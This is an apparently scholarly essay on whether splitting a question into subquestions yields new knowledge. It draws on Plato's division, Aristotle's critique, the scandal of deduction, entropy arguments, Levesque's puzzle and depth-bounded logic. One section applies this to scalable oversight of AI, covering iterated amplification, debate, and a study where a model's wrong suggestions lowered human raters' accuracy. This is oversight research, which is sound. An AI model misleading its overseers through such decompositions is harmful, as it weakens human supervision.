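# Can splitting a problem into subquestions yield knowledge that the one who splits it lacks?

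## What it means to split a question, and what a person can lack

Decomposing a question means replacing it with smaller questions, answering those, and combining the answers into an answer to the original. Builders do this when they price a house room by room. Plato did it when he defined a thing by splitting a wide kind into narrower ones until only that thing remained. Aristotle objected that this procedure assumes what it ought to prove, and logicians kept discussing the objection long after him. The objection now matters in practice too, because researchers have proposed that people could supervise powerful AI systems by splitting up judgements that are too hard to make at once.

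A puzzle lies behind the objection. If a person splits a question into parts and answers every part from what she already knows, how can she end up knowing more?

This puzzle is closely related to what the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka called the "scandal of deduction". Duncombe, in *The Scandal of Deduction and Aristotle's Method for Discovering Syllogisms*, states it as a short argument: if a deductive argument is valid, its conclusion is not novel; if the conclusion is not novel, the argument is not useful; so no valid argument is useful. The first premise seems plausible because of examples like one of Carl Hempel's, which D'Agostino and Floridi (2008) quote in *The Enduring Scandal of Deduction*: from "this figure is a right triangle" we can deduce "this figure is a triangle", which only repeats part of what we had already said. Abramsky (2014), in *Two Puzzles About Computation*, similarly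 asks why we run a program when the program and its input together already imply the output.

Splitting a question can be worthwhile even when it yields no new conclusion, and many decompositions are not carried out by one person in her head. Those that are look a lot like deductions, so they seem unproductive for the same reasons deduction does.

### The four components

Anyone who splits a question (the decomposer) needs four things: the subquestions, their answers, a rule for combining those answers into an answer to the original question (the combination rule), and a reason to believe that these subquestions and this rule settle the original question. The answers come from an answerer, who may be the decomposer or someone else.

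The physicist Enrico Fermi once asked his students in Chicago how many piano tuners worked in the city. *Piano tuners*, a classroom page from the Australian Association of Mathematics Teachers, works through the estimate. With about three million people and four to a family, Chicago has 750,000 families. If one family in five owns a piano, there are 150,000 pianos. A tuner who services four pianos a day, five days a week, fifty weeks a year, services 1,000 a year. Dividing 150,000 by 1,000 gives 150 tuners. The subquestions are about families, pianos and working days, the numbers are their answers, and the combination rule is to multiply and divide them.

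It is easy to leave unstated why the answers to the parts should determine the answer to the whole. Fresno State's *Piano Tuners Estimate*, which sets the same exercise, lists this reason as a separate assumption: owners have their pianos tuned once a year on average. Without a premise like this, the number of pianos has no bearing on the number of tuners. If owners actually wait two years between tunings, the estimate would be twice as high as it should be, even if every figure about families, pianos and working hours were correct.

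Outlook Business' *Upgrading Your Vision* fills in the same outline with different numbers. It starts from 50,000 pianos, allows two hours for each tuning and 1,600 working hours a year for each tuner, and gets 62.5, which it rounds up to 63. The two totals differ by a factor of about 2.4, within the factor of 2 or 3 that AAMT allows for error. This is weak evidence that either total is right, because both assume yearly tuning and would both be wrong if that assumption were false.

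The logic of questions has an exact version of the fourth component. Wiśniewski (2017) defines when a question Q implies a subquestion Q₁ on the basis of a set of background premises X. Write dQ for the set of direct answers to Q. The definition has two conditions:

- For each answer A in dQ, if A and the premises in X are true, then some answer in dQ₁ is true. (The subquestion has a true answer whenever the main question does.)
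- For each answer B in dQ₁, there is a non-empty proper subset Y of dQ such that, if B and the premises in X are true, some answer in Y is true. (Whatever the reply to the subquestion, it narrows the field.)

Suppose Q is "Which of Ann, Ben and Carl took the money?" and Q₁ is "Did the thief use a key?" If X includes the premises that only Ann and Ben have keys and that nobody with a key would break in without it, then "yes" leaves Ann and Ben, and "no" leaves Carl. Without these premises, neither answer rules anyone out, so Q₁ is no longer part of Q, even though its wording hasn't changed.

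Working decompositions often meet a looser standard. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, a paper on training AI systems, give the example of comparing two designs for a city's public transport. A person could ask which design is more useful, which costs less, and what might go wrong with each. No formula combines the answers. The person has to decide how much a given benefit is worth and what risks to accept, so the combination rule includes value judgements that are in none of the answers. Christiano and colleagues require only that the sub-answers improve the person's judgement, even if they don't settle the question.

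### What the decomposer may lack

A person who cannot answer a question may lack data. For example, a student who does not know whether one in five Chicago families owns a piano or one in twenty will not find out by thinking harder, because someone has to do a count or remember one.

A person may also have all the data but not have drawn the inference. Anyone who understands the phrase "the thousandth prime number" has everything needed to work out which number it is, yet few people could say that it is 7,919. Abramsky describes this as the difference between implicit and explicit knowledge. The phrase implicitly specifies the number, the numeral gives it in usable form, and getting from one to the other takes computational steps and working space. What counts as a gain depends on who is computing. A child who works out 3 × 5 learns that it is 15, while someone who wants the prime factors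 of 15 starts with 15 and learns that they are 3 and 5.

Philosophers often set this kind of ignorance aside by supposing that a reasoner knows every consequence of what she knows, an idealisation called logical omniscience. This leaves out a great deal, because consequences can be hard to work out even in the simplest branch of logic, which deals only in "and", "or", "not" and "if". One can check an argument there by writing out a truth table with a row for every combination of true and false, but with thirty basic sentences the table has over a billion rows. D'Agostino and Floridi point out that a well-known conjecture in computer science implies that no feasible procedure can check every such argument. A reasoner may therefore miss an inference because nobody could draw it in practice, rather than because she was inattentive.

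The remaining kind of lack is harder to define. The decomposer may not have the concept or skill she needs to pose the problem. Aristotle's method for finding arguments, as Duncombe reconstructs it, shows where this matters. To prove that all biologists are scholars, one lists the groups whose members are all scholars (geneticists, physicists, scientists) and the things that all biologists are (rational, human, scientists). "Scientist" is on both lists, so the question splits into whether all biologists are scientists and whether all scientists are scholars. Comparing the lists is mechanical, but writing them takes some insight into what the words mean, and a person who has never met the idea of a scientist will not write it down.

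Wiśniewski's formal theory of subquestions, in *Erotetic Search Scenarios, Problem-Solving, and Deduction*, does not fill that gap, because it assumes that anyone who knows a question knows what would count as an answer and can specify the set of possible answers. He grants that this assumption restricts the range of his proposal. The proposal therefore does not cover someone who lacks the relevant concept.

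### What it may gain

The most obvious gain from splitting a question is a true answer where the person had none or had a false one. Splitting can also justify an answer the person already has. If a student guesses "150" and happens to be right, estimating the number from subquestions gives her a reason to believe it. But it can also produce a true answer without justifying it, when two mistaken sub-answers offset each other and the total is right by luck.

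A person can have a well-justified answer and still lack understanding. A directory that listed every piano tuner in Chicago would give a better-justified number than Fermi's method, but it would not explain why a city of that size supports about that many. Duncombe finds the same distinction in Aristotle, who separated proofs that something is so from proofs of why it is so. In Duncombe's example, one can deduce that geneticists are scholars from their being lab workers or from their being scientists, but only the second deduction explains why they are scholars.

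This is how Duncombe responds to the scandal. Aristotle's recipe works back from a conclusion to premises, so the conclusion cannot be new to the person who uses it. But she may still become certain of something she had only suspected, or see how it fits with other things she knows. The puzzle's second premise, that an argument without a novel conclusion is useless, is therefore false. That seems right, but it does not help a person who starts without a candidate answer, and she most wants to know whether splitting the question will bring her closer to one.

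### Closed and open cases

This report calls a decomposition closed when the decomposer, or copies of the decomposer, answer every part, and open when another party or an observation answers at least one. University of Houston's *Back of an Envelope* says that Fermi had his students use what they already knew instead of consulting the phone book or the musicians' union, so their decomposition was closed. If a student looked up the number of households, the decomposition would become open, even though the subquestions stayed the same.

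Whether a decomposition is closed or open determines which gaps it can fill. A closed one can supply a missing inference but not missing data about the world. An open one can supply data, and it may also supply a missing concept if the other party knows more than the decomposer. Abramsky compares information to heat. Information is presumably conserved in the total system, but one part of the system can gain some from its surroundings, as a body can gain heat from its environment. On this view, asking whether information has increased makes sense only if we specify whose information we mean.

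Hintikka built a theory of inquiry on this contrast. In his model, which *An Inquisitive Formalization of Interrogative Inquiry* summarises, an Inquirer tries to establish a conclusion. At each step she can either draw a consequence from what she has or put a question to Nature and add the reply to her premises. Genot and Gulz describe the Inquirer as asking "small" questions to answer a "big" one. Drawing consequences guides her choice of small questions, and the replies supply the facts.

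Many decompositions that look closed have openings at the bottom. One of the test problems that Christiano and colleagues use is a shuffling rule σ, which sends each of up to 64 items to another item, and the question is where an item x ends up after k applications, written σᵏ(x). The decomposition halves the number of steps:

σ²ᵏ(x) = σᵏ(σᵏ(x)), and σ²ᵏ⁺¹(x) = σ(σᵏ(σᵏ(x))).

To find σ⁵(x), the system finds σ²(x), applies σ² to the result, and then applies σ once more. Copies of one model answer the questions about higher powers. The answer to "what is σ(x)?", which the paper calls a primitive question, comes directly from the table that defines σ rather than from a copy. All the system's information about this particular shuffle comes from those look-ups. Without them, the copies could pass questions to one another indefinitely without determining where σ sends any item.

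Many disputes about decomposition come from confusing these cases. Someone who says that splitting a question adds nothing is right about a closed decomposition when the missing thing is data. Someone who replies that detectives learn by asking one small question after another is also right, but detectives get new data from witnesses. A third person may point to mathematics, where people find things out without witnesses because what they lacked was inference. Nuñez Hernández (2024) makes a related distinction between implication, a relation that holds among propositions whether or not anyone notices, and deductive reasoning, a mental process that can produce new knowledge. "The answer was already contained in the parts" is a claim about implication, and it leaves open whether anybody knew the answer.

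### Why this matters for supervising AI

AI systems now produce plans, proofs and programs that the people responsible for them cannot reliably assess as a whole. A person who cannot judge a whole answer might still be able to judge its parts. If so, she could supervise work that she cannot judge unaided. Otherwise, splitting the work would give her unjustified confidence.

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) defines *scalable oversight* as the problem of how a weaker overseer can supervise a stronger AI system. *Iterated amplification*, proposed by Christiano and colleagues, trains a model on answers that a person reaches by splitting questions and passing the parts to copies of the current model. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes *debate*, in which two AI systems argue over an answer and a human judge decides which gave the most true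 and useful information.

Amplification and debate place different demands on the person. Harth (2020), in *A guide to Iterated Amplification & Debate*, notes that under amplification she must find the subquestions herself (unless she hands that task to the model too), and she may not be clever enough to find a good split even if one exists. In debate, the AI systems choose which part to contest, and she needs at most to judge whether the split is valid. Debate can therefore make up for a skill she lacks, but not for missing data. Irving and colleagues observe that two debaters cannot usefully argue over whether a coin came up heads if nobody ever reveals the coin.

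It also matters who answers the subquestions. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) had a model divide oversight tasks into subtasks, suggest answers where it was confident, and leave the rest to human raters. Panels of three raters were right on 62.5% of items without this help and 64.5% with it. On the items that the model got wrong when working alone, their accuracy fell from 36.2% to 21.8% with the help. The comparison does not isolate the effect of splitting, because the raters also saw the model's suggestions, which covered 96% of the subtasks on one of the eight datasets. This was an open decomposition for the raters, and some of the information they received from outside was wrong.

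## The case that division only restates what was granted

Plato's method of division is one of the oldest procedures for answering a question by splitting it. It is meant to say what a thing is, which the characters in Plato's dialogues often try and fail to do. As Vlasits (2017) recounts in *Platonic Division and the Origins of Aristotelian Logic*, Euthyphro first defines piety as what he is doing at that moment, which leaves out every other pious act. He then tries "what the gods love", which includes impious acts too, and "what all the gods love", which doesn't explain what makes an act pious. Socrates suggests that piety is a part of justice, so they could ask which part it is.

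Division turns this suggestion into a routine. After each split, the divider decides which part the thing belongs to, and then splits that part.

### The angler, cut by cut

In the *Sophist*, which the online library Perseus carries in English, a visitor from Elea and a young man called Theaetetus want to define the sophist, a paid teacher of virtue and argument. They practise on the angler because everyone knows what an angler is. They agree that he has an art, and then they make nine cuts:

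| Kind to split | Part set aside | Part kept |
|---|---|---|
| Art | Producing things | Acquiring things |
| Acquiring | By voluntary exchange | By coercion |
| Coercion | Open (fighting) | Secret (hunting) |
| Hunting | Lifeless things | Animals |
| Animal hunting | Land animals | Swimming animals |
| Hunting of swimming animals | Birds | Fish |
| Fishing | With nets and baskets | By striking |
| Striking | At night, by firelight | By day, with barbs |
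| Striking with barbs | From above, with a trident | From below, with a hook |

The visitor proposes the cuts, and Theaetetus agrees to each one and to which part contains angling. They then string together the parts they kept, which defines angling as the acquisitive, coercive art of hunting fish by day, striking them with a hook and pulling upwards.

Theaetetus could have recognised an angler beforehand. The division gave him an account of how angling resembles and differs from netting, fowling and trade.

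### Cutting where the joints are

Plato thought a subject could be divided badly. In the *Phaedrus* (1914 translation), Socrates compares a bad divider to a clumsy carver who breaks the parts and misses the natural joints. In the *Statesman* (1925 translation), a visitor asks a boy called Young Socrates to split the art of tending herds in two, and the boy proposes the care of humans and the care of beasts. The visitor objects that this is like dividing humanity into Greeks and barbarians, a single name for countless peoples with no common descent or language, or dividing the numbers into 10,000 and all the rest. It would be better, he says, to divide numbers into odd and even and people into male and female. He adds that a crane that could think might divide animals into cranes and beasts, and put us among the beasts.

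Every real kind is part of a wider kind, but not every part is a real kind. The visitor advises cutting through the middle because both halves are then more likely to be real kinds.

In a later paper, *Division, Syllogistic, and Science in Prior Analytics I.31*, Vlasits (2021) interprets this advice as a way of limiting error. He finds two rules in Plato: go through more intermediate steps rather than fewer, and split each kind into as few parts as possible. Young Socrates broke the first rule without going wrong, because "human" already implies everything that a slower division would have stated. But someone who separated 10,000 from all other numbers in one step would never notice that it is even.

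These rules help only a person who can tell a real kind from a mere part. When Young Socrates asks how to do that, the visitor postpones the question, saying it would take them too far from their subject. Leibniz later found a similar gap in Descartes's advice to divide difficulties into parts.

### What the divider has to ask for

Aristotle, in *Prior Analytics*, calls division "a weak syllogism". A syllogism is an argument whose conclusion follows necessarily from its premises. His example is a division meant to define man, and it begins with an argument that does meet this standard:

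1. Every animal is either mortal or immortal.
2. Man is an animal.
3. Therefore man is either mortal or immortal.

The division shows only that man is either mortal or immortal. The divider wants to establish that man is mortal, but this doesn't follow, so she has to ask her respondent to grant it. Aristotle calls this begging the question, because she assumes what she should have proved. The same thing happens at the next division. Every mortal animal is footed or footless, and man is a mortal animal, so man is footed or footless. She again has to ask her respondent to grant that man is footed.

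Aristotle traces the failure to the term that links the premises. To prove that man is mortal, one needs a term that applies to all men and only to mortal things. "Needs food" would work if everything that needs food is mortal. The divider instead uses "animal", which she has just split into mortal and immortal, so being an animal can't settle which man is. Arguing that all men are mortal because all men and all mortals are animals would be invalid, since the same reasoning would show that all dogs are cats.

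Vlasits considers a possible exception to the claim that division only restates what was granted. Once the divider has placed man among the mortals, she can apparently infer that man is not immortal without asking for that separately. But the inference requires that nothing fall on both sides of the cut, which Plato did not always demand. Even when the inference works, it only restates the granted answer in negative form.

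The objection is most serious where the answer is unknown. Aristotle's example is whether the diagonal of a square is commensurable with its side, meaning that some unit of length, however small, fits a whole number of times into both. A divider can say that every length is either commensurable or incommensurable with the side, and that the diagonal is a length. She then has to say which the diagonal is, and division doesn't help her decide. She never got stuck this way with the angler, because Theaetetus already knew what anglers do.

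### What the finished definition takes for granted

Aristotle argues in *Posterior Analytics* that even if the respondent grants every feature, and each is true of man, the divider still has not shown that these features together define man. She has assumed that each belongs to his essence (what it is to be a man), and that she has left out nothing and added nothing superfluous.

Vlasits gives examples of how division can go wrong. Someone might add "grammatical" to the definition of man. Only humans can learn grammar, so the longer definition still picks out exactly the right creatures, but knowing grammar is not part of what a human is. Someone might also stop too early, at "footed animal", or skip a step and write "two-footed animal" instead of "two-footed land animal".

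The *Sophist* (text on Perseus) shows how serious this is. After defining the angler, the visitor and Theaetetus define the sophist in four different ways, as a hunter of rich young men, a travelling merchant in knowledge about virtue, a local seller of the same goods, and a man who makes money from private arguments. Each time, Theaetetus agrees that they have found the sophist. All four definitions might be true of sophists, but nothing in the procedure determines which one states what a sophist is.

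In the terms of the Fermi piano tuner example, this objection concerns the reason for believing that these subquestions settle the original question. Even if every sub-answer is true, the person who splits the problem also needs that reason, and answering more subquestions will not provide it.

### What Aristotle left to division

Theodor Ebert and Ulrich Nortmann, whom Vlasits quotes, think Aristotle's comparison of division with syllogisms is unfair, because Plato used division to find definitions and never to deduce them. Plato does sometimes call a division a demonstration, but probably not in Aristotle's technical sense. Plato's follower Xenocrates kept division and demonstration apart. He divided everything into the good, the bad and the neither good nor bad, and then offered a separate proof that nothing falls outside these three. That proof would not have answered Aristotle, because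 he was willing to grant that the divider's options are exhaustive, and his complaint was about placing a thing under one of them.

Vlasits thinks it makes sense to compare division with the syllogism because Plato and Aristotle each wanted a method that would work in any subject and minimize errors, and both methods deal with how kinds contain one another. By showing that division could not do what the syllogism does, Aristotle brought out why valid arguments matter. They can refute a claim, establish things other than definitions, and lead someone from premises she has to a conclusion she does not yet know.

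This reading also explains why Aristotle went on using division. He held that definitions are among the starting points of proof and cannot themselves be proved, so failing to prove them is not a defect in a method that reaches them another way. In the *Posterior Analytics* he compares division with induction (reasoning from instances), which also makes things clear without proving them. Later in the same work he recommends division for checking that no element of a definition is missing and for putting the elements in order, since "animal, tame, two-footed" and "two-footed, animal, tame" are not equally good.

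Scholars disagree about how much Aristotle's divider must already know. David Bronstein argues that she can discover some of the features that belong in the definition by dividing. Vlasits thinks the divider must have all of them before she starts. When Aristotle considers the objection that one might as well assume the whole definition at once, he replies only that the order matters. He also tells the divider to choose, at each stage, the feature that includes all the remaining ones, and she can't do that without a complete list. If Vlasits is right, division only puts the features she already had into a better order.

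### The same charge against deduction

Aristotle's remedy was the valid argument, but later critics said that it begged the question too. Sextus Empiricus, a sceptic who wrote around AD 200, made this charge in his *Outlines of Pyrrhonism*. One example is the argument that every human is an animal and Socrates is human, so Socrates is an animal. Sextus says we learn that every human is an animal by looking at particular humans, and a single exception would overturn the claim. We therefore need to know that Socrates is an animal before we can rely on the claim, so we can't use it to find that out.

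In 1843 John Stuart Mill asked, in the chapter *Of the Functions, and Logical Value, of the Syllogism*, whether a syllogism ever takes us from something known to something unknown. In his example, anyone who asserts that all men are mortal has already asserted that Socrates is mortal, so the conclusion adds nothing. Logic Museum names George Campbell among those who argued this way before Mill. That October, Blackwood's Edinburgh Magazine summed up the critics' view that once you admit the general premise, nothing is left to prove and the rest of the argument is circular.

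Mill still thought reasoning useful. In *A System of Logic, Ratiocinative and Inductive*, he argues that the real inference happens earlier. Our evidence that the Duke of Wellington (then still alive) will die is that other people have died, and we could infer his death directly from theirs. The statement that all men are mortal records what such evidence entitles us to expect, and when we apply it to the Duke we are reading our own notes. The notes are useful because memory is unreliable and because making a general statement forces us to check whether the evidence supports every case it covers.

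On this view, inference can still yield new knowledge, but the critics are right about deduction. All of that knowledge comes from the step beyond the observed cases, and applying the general statement afterwards adds none.

Richard Whately, who defended the syllogism, defined begging the question more narrowly. In his later definition, as Mill reports it, an argument begs the question if a premise plainly means the same as the conclusion, if the premise was proved from the conclusion, or if the audience would have no reason to accept the premise apart from the conclusion. Many deductions do not beg the question in this sense. If a theatre announces that every ticket sold after noon is void, a ticket holder can learn the rule before she looks at the time on her own ticket. The placing step in division still begs the question, because "man is mortal" is both what the respondent grants and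 what the divider wanted to show.

Whately can answer Sextus, whose objection depends on how we came to believe the premise, but he cannot answer someone who says that the rule and the time on the ticket together already imply that the ticket is void.

### The modern form

The complaint that division only restates what was granted need not depend on where the premises come from. A statement gives information by ruling out some of the ways the world could be. In a valid argument, the conclusion is true wherever the premises are all true, so the premises together already rule out every possibility that the conclusion does.

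Information theory makes the argument quantitative. The entropy H(X) measures, in bits, how uncertain an unknown X is. If X has n equally likely values, H(X) is log₂ n, so two values give one bit and eight give three. Let W be the fact in question, A the list of sub-answers, and Z the final answer that the combination rule produces from A.

The chain rule of entropy is:

H(A, Z) = H(A) + H(Z | A)

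The uncertainty about the sub-answers A and the final answer Z together equals the uncertainty about A plus whatever uncertainty about Z remains once we know A. If the rule computes Z from A, none remains, so H(Z | A) = 0 and H(A, Z) = H(A). The final answer therefore adds no information to the sub-answers.

We also want to know how much the final answer tells us about the world. The mutual information I(W; A) is the amount by which learning A reduces our uncertainty about W on average, or H(W) − H(W | A). The data-processing inequality is:

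I(W; Z) ≤ I(W; A), whenever Z depends on W only through A

In words, processing the sub-answers cannot make them more informative about the world. The proof is short. The chain rule lets us split the information in A and Z together in two ways:

I(W; A, Z) = I(W; A) + I(W; Z | A) = I(W; Z) + I(W; A | Z)

Since Z depends on W only through A, it adds no information about W once A is known, so I(W; Z | A) is zero. I(W; A | Z) cannot be negative. Therefore, I(W; A) is at least as large as I(W; Z).

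In a closed decomposition, let K be everything the decomposer knows at the start. She uses K to choose the subquestions, and she or her copies use K to answer them, perhaps with some coin tosses independent of W. The inequality then gives I(W; Z) ≤ I(W; K), no matter how many subquestions she asks or how many copies answer them. In an open decomposition, she can end up with more information about W than K contains, but the extra amount is I(W; A | K), the information the answers add to what she already had.

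### Eight suspects and three questions

An inspector has eight equally likely suspects, so her uncertainty is log₂ 8 = 3 bits. Each suspect is either staff or a guest, left-handed or right-handed, and tall or short, and every combination occurs once. She splits "Who did it?" into three subquestions:

- Was the thief on the staff? A truthful answer leaves four suspects, or 2 bits.
- Was the thief left-handed? This leaves two suspects, or 1 bit.
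- Was the thief tall? This leaves one suspect, or 0 bits.

After the inspector wrote down her three questions, she still had eight suspects and 3 bits of uncertainty. Each answer then supplied one bit. Looking up which suspect was a tall, left-handed member of staff added nothing, because the three answers had already fixed the name. A witness who named the thief would have given her the same 3 bits without any splitting.

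Aristotle's example works the same way. "Man is mortal or immortal" carries zero bits, as does "the thief is left-handed or right-handed". The respondent who grants that man is mortal supplies the information, just as the witness does by saying "left-handed". The nine cuts that define the angler could carry at most nine bits, enough to pick out one kind from 512, and each bit would come from someone who could say where angling belongs.

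Good questions get more information out of a witness than bad ones, but choosing them does not itself supply any. Suppose the inspector instead asks whether it was Ann, whether it was Ben, and whether it was Carl. There is a 5 in 8 chance that all three answers are "no", and on average she gets only about 1.55 bits, compared with 3 from her original three questions. With either list, she still has 3 bits of uncertainty until somebody answers.

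Suppose there is no witness and she answers the three questions herself. If she has no evidence, she can toss a coin for each one. She will still get a name by applying a valid rule to her answers, but the name will be right one time in eight, the same as if she had picked a suspect at random.

If the assumptions hold, the argument proves that splitting a question and combining the answers cannot tell anyone more about the world than she and her answerers already knew between them. This is true of any scheme of subquestions, so more careful thinking cannot replace missing evidence.

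But suppose the inspector does have the evidence. Separate pages of her notebook record that the thief was on the staff, left-handed, and tall, but she has never put these facts together. Given the notebook, the entropy of the thief's identity is zero, so by this measure she has nothing left to learn, even though she could not tell a colleague whom to arrest. The thousandth prime number also has zero entropy, even for people who don't know what it is. The calculation assumes that the inspector is logically omniscient, meaning that she sees every consequence of what she knows. Defenders of decomposition reject this assumption because no actual reasoner can do this.

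## The case that working through parts yields new knowledge

Plato's *Meno* contains an early attempt to show that someone can learn from questions alone. Meno asks how anyone can search for something he doesn't know, since he wouldn't recognise it if he came across it. Socrates answers that learning is recollecting what the soul already knew. To show this, he questions one of Meno's slaves, a boy who speaks Greek but has never studied geometry.

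### The boy and the diagonal

Socrates draws a square with two-foot sides, and the boy works out that its area is four square feet. Socrates asks how long the sides of a square with twice that area are. The boy says twice as long, or four feet. Socrates draws the four-foot square and asks how many of the original squares fit into it. Four fit, so its area is sixteen square feet, but the boy wanted eight. He sees that the side must be between two and four feet long, so he tries three. That gives nine square feet, and he admits that he doesn't know how long the side is.

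Socrates then fits four two-foot squares together and draws a line across each from corner to corner, so that the four lines enclose a tilted square in the middle. He asks three more questions:

- How many of the halves lie inside the tilted square? Four.
- How many halves make up one of the original squares? Two.
- What is four to two? Double.

The tilted square therefore has an area of eight square feet, and its side is the diagonal of the original square. Aristotle later used this diagonal as his example of a question that division can't settle. It is √8 feet long, or about 2.83, and no whole number or fraction equals √8 exactly. The boy could never have found the length by guessing, so Socrates lets him point to the line instead.

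Socrates insists that he taught the boy nothing and only asked questions. This claim has some merit. The boy committed himself to two wrong answers and gave up each one after doing the sums. He could check every step of the final argument against the figure in front of him. If Socrates had just told him that the square on the diagonal has twice the area of the original, the boy would have had to take his word for it.

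But the boy never thinks of the diagonal. Socrates draws it, and after that the boy only needs to count to four. Someone who didn't know the answer would have had little reason to draw that line rather than another.

Each reading fits a different part of the conversation. The questions that expose the wrong answers take no special knowledge. Anyone who doubted that a four-foot side was right could have asked how big a square with four-foot sides is, so the boy could have refuted himself. But to show that the boy could find the diagonal on his own, Plato would have had to leave him alone with the problem.

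Here, too, the person who learns is the answerer. Socrates, who splits the question, already knew the answer. So the episode supports the claim that someone can learn by working through parts that another person has chosen, but not that the chooser learns by choosing them. Socrates doesn't even credit the boy with knowledge yet. He says the boy's new opinions are like a dream, and will become knowledge only if someone questions him about the same things many times and in many ways.

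### A subquestion that nobody answers

A puzzle by Hector Levesque, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, is a better test, because the solver has to split the question herself. Jack is looking at Anne, and Anne is looking at George. Jack is married and George is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried person? The options are "yes", "no" and "cannot be determined".

Nothing in the puzzle reveals whether Anne is married, so it is tempting to choose "cannot be determined". But she either is or isn't:

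- If Anne is married, then she is a married person looking at George, who is unmarried.
- If Anne is unmarried, then Jack is a married person looking at her.

The solver splits the question by whether Anne is married. The answer is "yes" in both cases, so the solver knows it is "yes" without learning whether Anne is married. If the solver started out thinking the two cases equally likely, she still has one bit of uncertainty about Anne at the end. She also can't say which married person is doing the looking.

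Aristotle's divider also had an exhaustive pair of options, mortal and immortal, but those lead to different definitions, so she needed her respondent to grant one. In Levesque's puzzle both options lead to the same answer, so the solver doesn't need anyone to grant either. A split settles a question without outside help whenever every possible answer to the subquestion gives the same answer to the main one. Aristotle's charge of begging the question doesn't apply here, because the solver never assumes what she set out to prove.

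The psychologist Keith Stanovich reports in Scientific American's *Rational and Irrational Thought* that more than 80 percent of people choose "cannot be determined". In his work with Maggie Toplak and Richard West, people with high IQs were only slightly more likely than others to go through the cases without prompting. More generally, he puts the correlation between IQ and avoiding this sort of mental shortcut at 0.20 to 0.30.

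Most people can do the reasoning once they know they need to, such as when "cannot be determined" is not an option. Removing that option also removes the most popular wrong answer, so better scores alone wouldn't prove that people had reasoned through the cases. But University of Toronto Magazine describes a similar result when people are told to consider all the possibilities. If that is right, most people who miss the puzzle have the facts and the logical skill but fail to ask about Anne.

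Informal polls gave similar results. Mental Floss' *This 'Marriage' Logic Puzzle Stumps Over 70 Percent of People* reports that when the Guardian put a version of the puzzle to its readers in 2016, 72 percent of about 200,000 respondents got it wrong. Syntagm, a website about interface design, tried a version with coloured blocks in place of people, and 44.1 percent of 463 respondents answered correctly, compared with 27.7 percent in the Guardian's poll. The wording may explain the gap, perhaps because readers start wondering about Anne's life, but differences between the two self-selected groups could explain it just as well.

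### Hintikka's two kinds of information

What do people gain when they finally see that the answer is "yes", if the premises already rule out every other answer? Hintikka, who named this puzzle the scandal of deduction, imagined a clever freshman who hears that logic has no factual content and asks in what sense it then gives us new information.

In his own reply, he distinguishes two measures of information. Suppose we write out complete descriptions of how the world might be, each with a limit on how many individuals it relates to one another at once. A routine check shows that some of these descriptions contradict themselves. Others are also contradictory, but the contradiction appears only after we expand the description to include more individuals. We measure *surface information* by counting every description that passes the routine check as possible, and *depth information* by counting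 only those that are consistent.

When a reasoner expands a description, finds the hidden contradiction and rules the description out, her surface information grows. Her depth information stays the same, because it never included that possibility. Depth information therefore assumes logical omniscience, as the entropy calculation for the inspector does. In first-order logic, the logic of "all" and "some", no mechanical procedure can find every hidden contradiction, so we can't in general calculate depth information. Hintikka thought such a measure close to absurd, since we want to measure information partly to review what we know.

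On Hintikka's account, the informative steps are those that introduce new individuals. "Everyone has a parent" implies that everyone has a grandparent. We can show this by picking a person, taking her parent, and applying the premise again to that parent. This brings in a third person, although the premise relates only two at a time. Hintikka compared such steps to the extra lines that geometers add to a figure. Socrates's diagonals are such lines, which fits the impression that the boy needed them and couldn't have found the answer from the original square alone.

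The logician Sebastian Sequoiah-Grayson objected that the measure covers too few deductions, and D'Agostino and Floridi agree. It applies only to some arguments about relations. It gives no gain for arguments that use only statements about properties, such as "all men are mortal", or for arguments in propositional logic, which deals only with "and", "or", "not" and "if". Hintikka accepted this result for propositional logic, which he regarded as truly uninformative because a truth table can settle any argument in it.

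Levesque's puzzle shows why this is hard to accept. Most people get it wrong, yet solving it adds no surface information, because everyone relevant is named and we can restate the puzzle entirely in propositional terms.

### Virtual information

D'Agostino and Floridi keep Hintikka's idea that information comes at different depths, but they judge depth by whether the reasoner can reach the conclusion using only information she has.

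Someone who splits a problem can often draw a conclusion using only what she already knows. If she knows that the key is in the drawer or in her coat, and that it isn't in the drawer, she can infer that it is in her coat. Anyone who understands "or" can do this without supposing anything. Reasoning by cases, however, requires suppositions. The solver of Levesque's puzzle supposes first that Anne is married and then that Anne is unmarried. She knows neither to be true, and one is false. D'Agostino and Floridi call what she supposes *virtual information*, a term borrowed from physics, where virtual particles appear and vanish before anyone can observe them.

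D'Agostino and Floridi compare this with one of Euclid's proofs about triangles. On a common interpretation, Euclid moves one triangle on top of another to show that they match. If the triangles are mirror images, he has to lift one off the page and turn it over. Creatures who lived in a flat world would have to imagine a space they had never been in, even though the proof begins and ends in the plane. Similarly, a reasoner who supposes something and later drops the supposition goes beyond the information she has and then returns to it. D'Agostino and Floridi think this is why it is so easy to overlook that she learned anything on the way.

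The depth of an argument is the number of suppositions the reasoner must hold at once. An argument has depth 0 if it needs none. It has depth 1 if at some points she must suppose that a basic sentence is true, then that it is false, and reach the same result by depth-0 steps each time. At depth 2, she must make a further supposition inside the first, and so on.

The puzzle can be written with three sentences whose truth is in question: "Jack is married", "Anne is married" and "George is married". Two premises link them to the answer:

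- If Anne is married and George is not, the answer is "yes".
- If Jack is married and Anne is not, the answer is "yes".

The solver knows that Jack is married and that George isn't. To get "yes" from either premise, she also needs to know whether Anne is married, so no depth-0 step gets her there. But the answer is "yes" whether she supposes that Anne is married or that Anne isn't. Because one supposition about Anne is enough, the puzzle has depth 1.

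Depth also explains how logic can be easy in small amounts but overwhelming in general. D'Agostino and Floridi state that, for a problem of size n, a procedure can decide whether a conclusion follows at depth k in a number of steps that grows no faster than n²ᵏ⁺². This bound is n² at depth 0, n⁴ at depth 1 and n⁶ at depth 2, so doubling the size of the problem multiplies it by 4, 16 and 64 respectively. A truth table grows much faster, because every extra basic sentence doubles the number of rows.

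For any fixed depth, the work stays within a power of n, which computer scientists count as feasible. Each extra level raises that power by two, and whatever limit we choose, some valid arguments need more depth. Without a limit, the bound becomes exponential. If the standard conjecture about such problems is true, no method will avoid this in general.

The account now also covers first-order logic, which Hintikka studied. In *Hintikka on the informativeness of logical deduction*, D’Agostino and Larese propose a hierarchy that includes a measure of how many individuals a reasoner must consider together. D’Agostino, Larese and Modgil (2025) develop rules for it in *Extending Depth-Bounded Reasoning to First-order Logic*.

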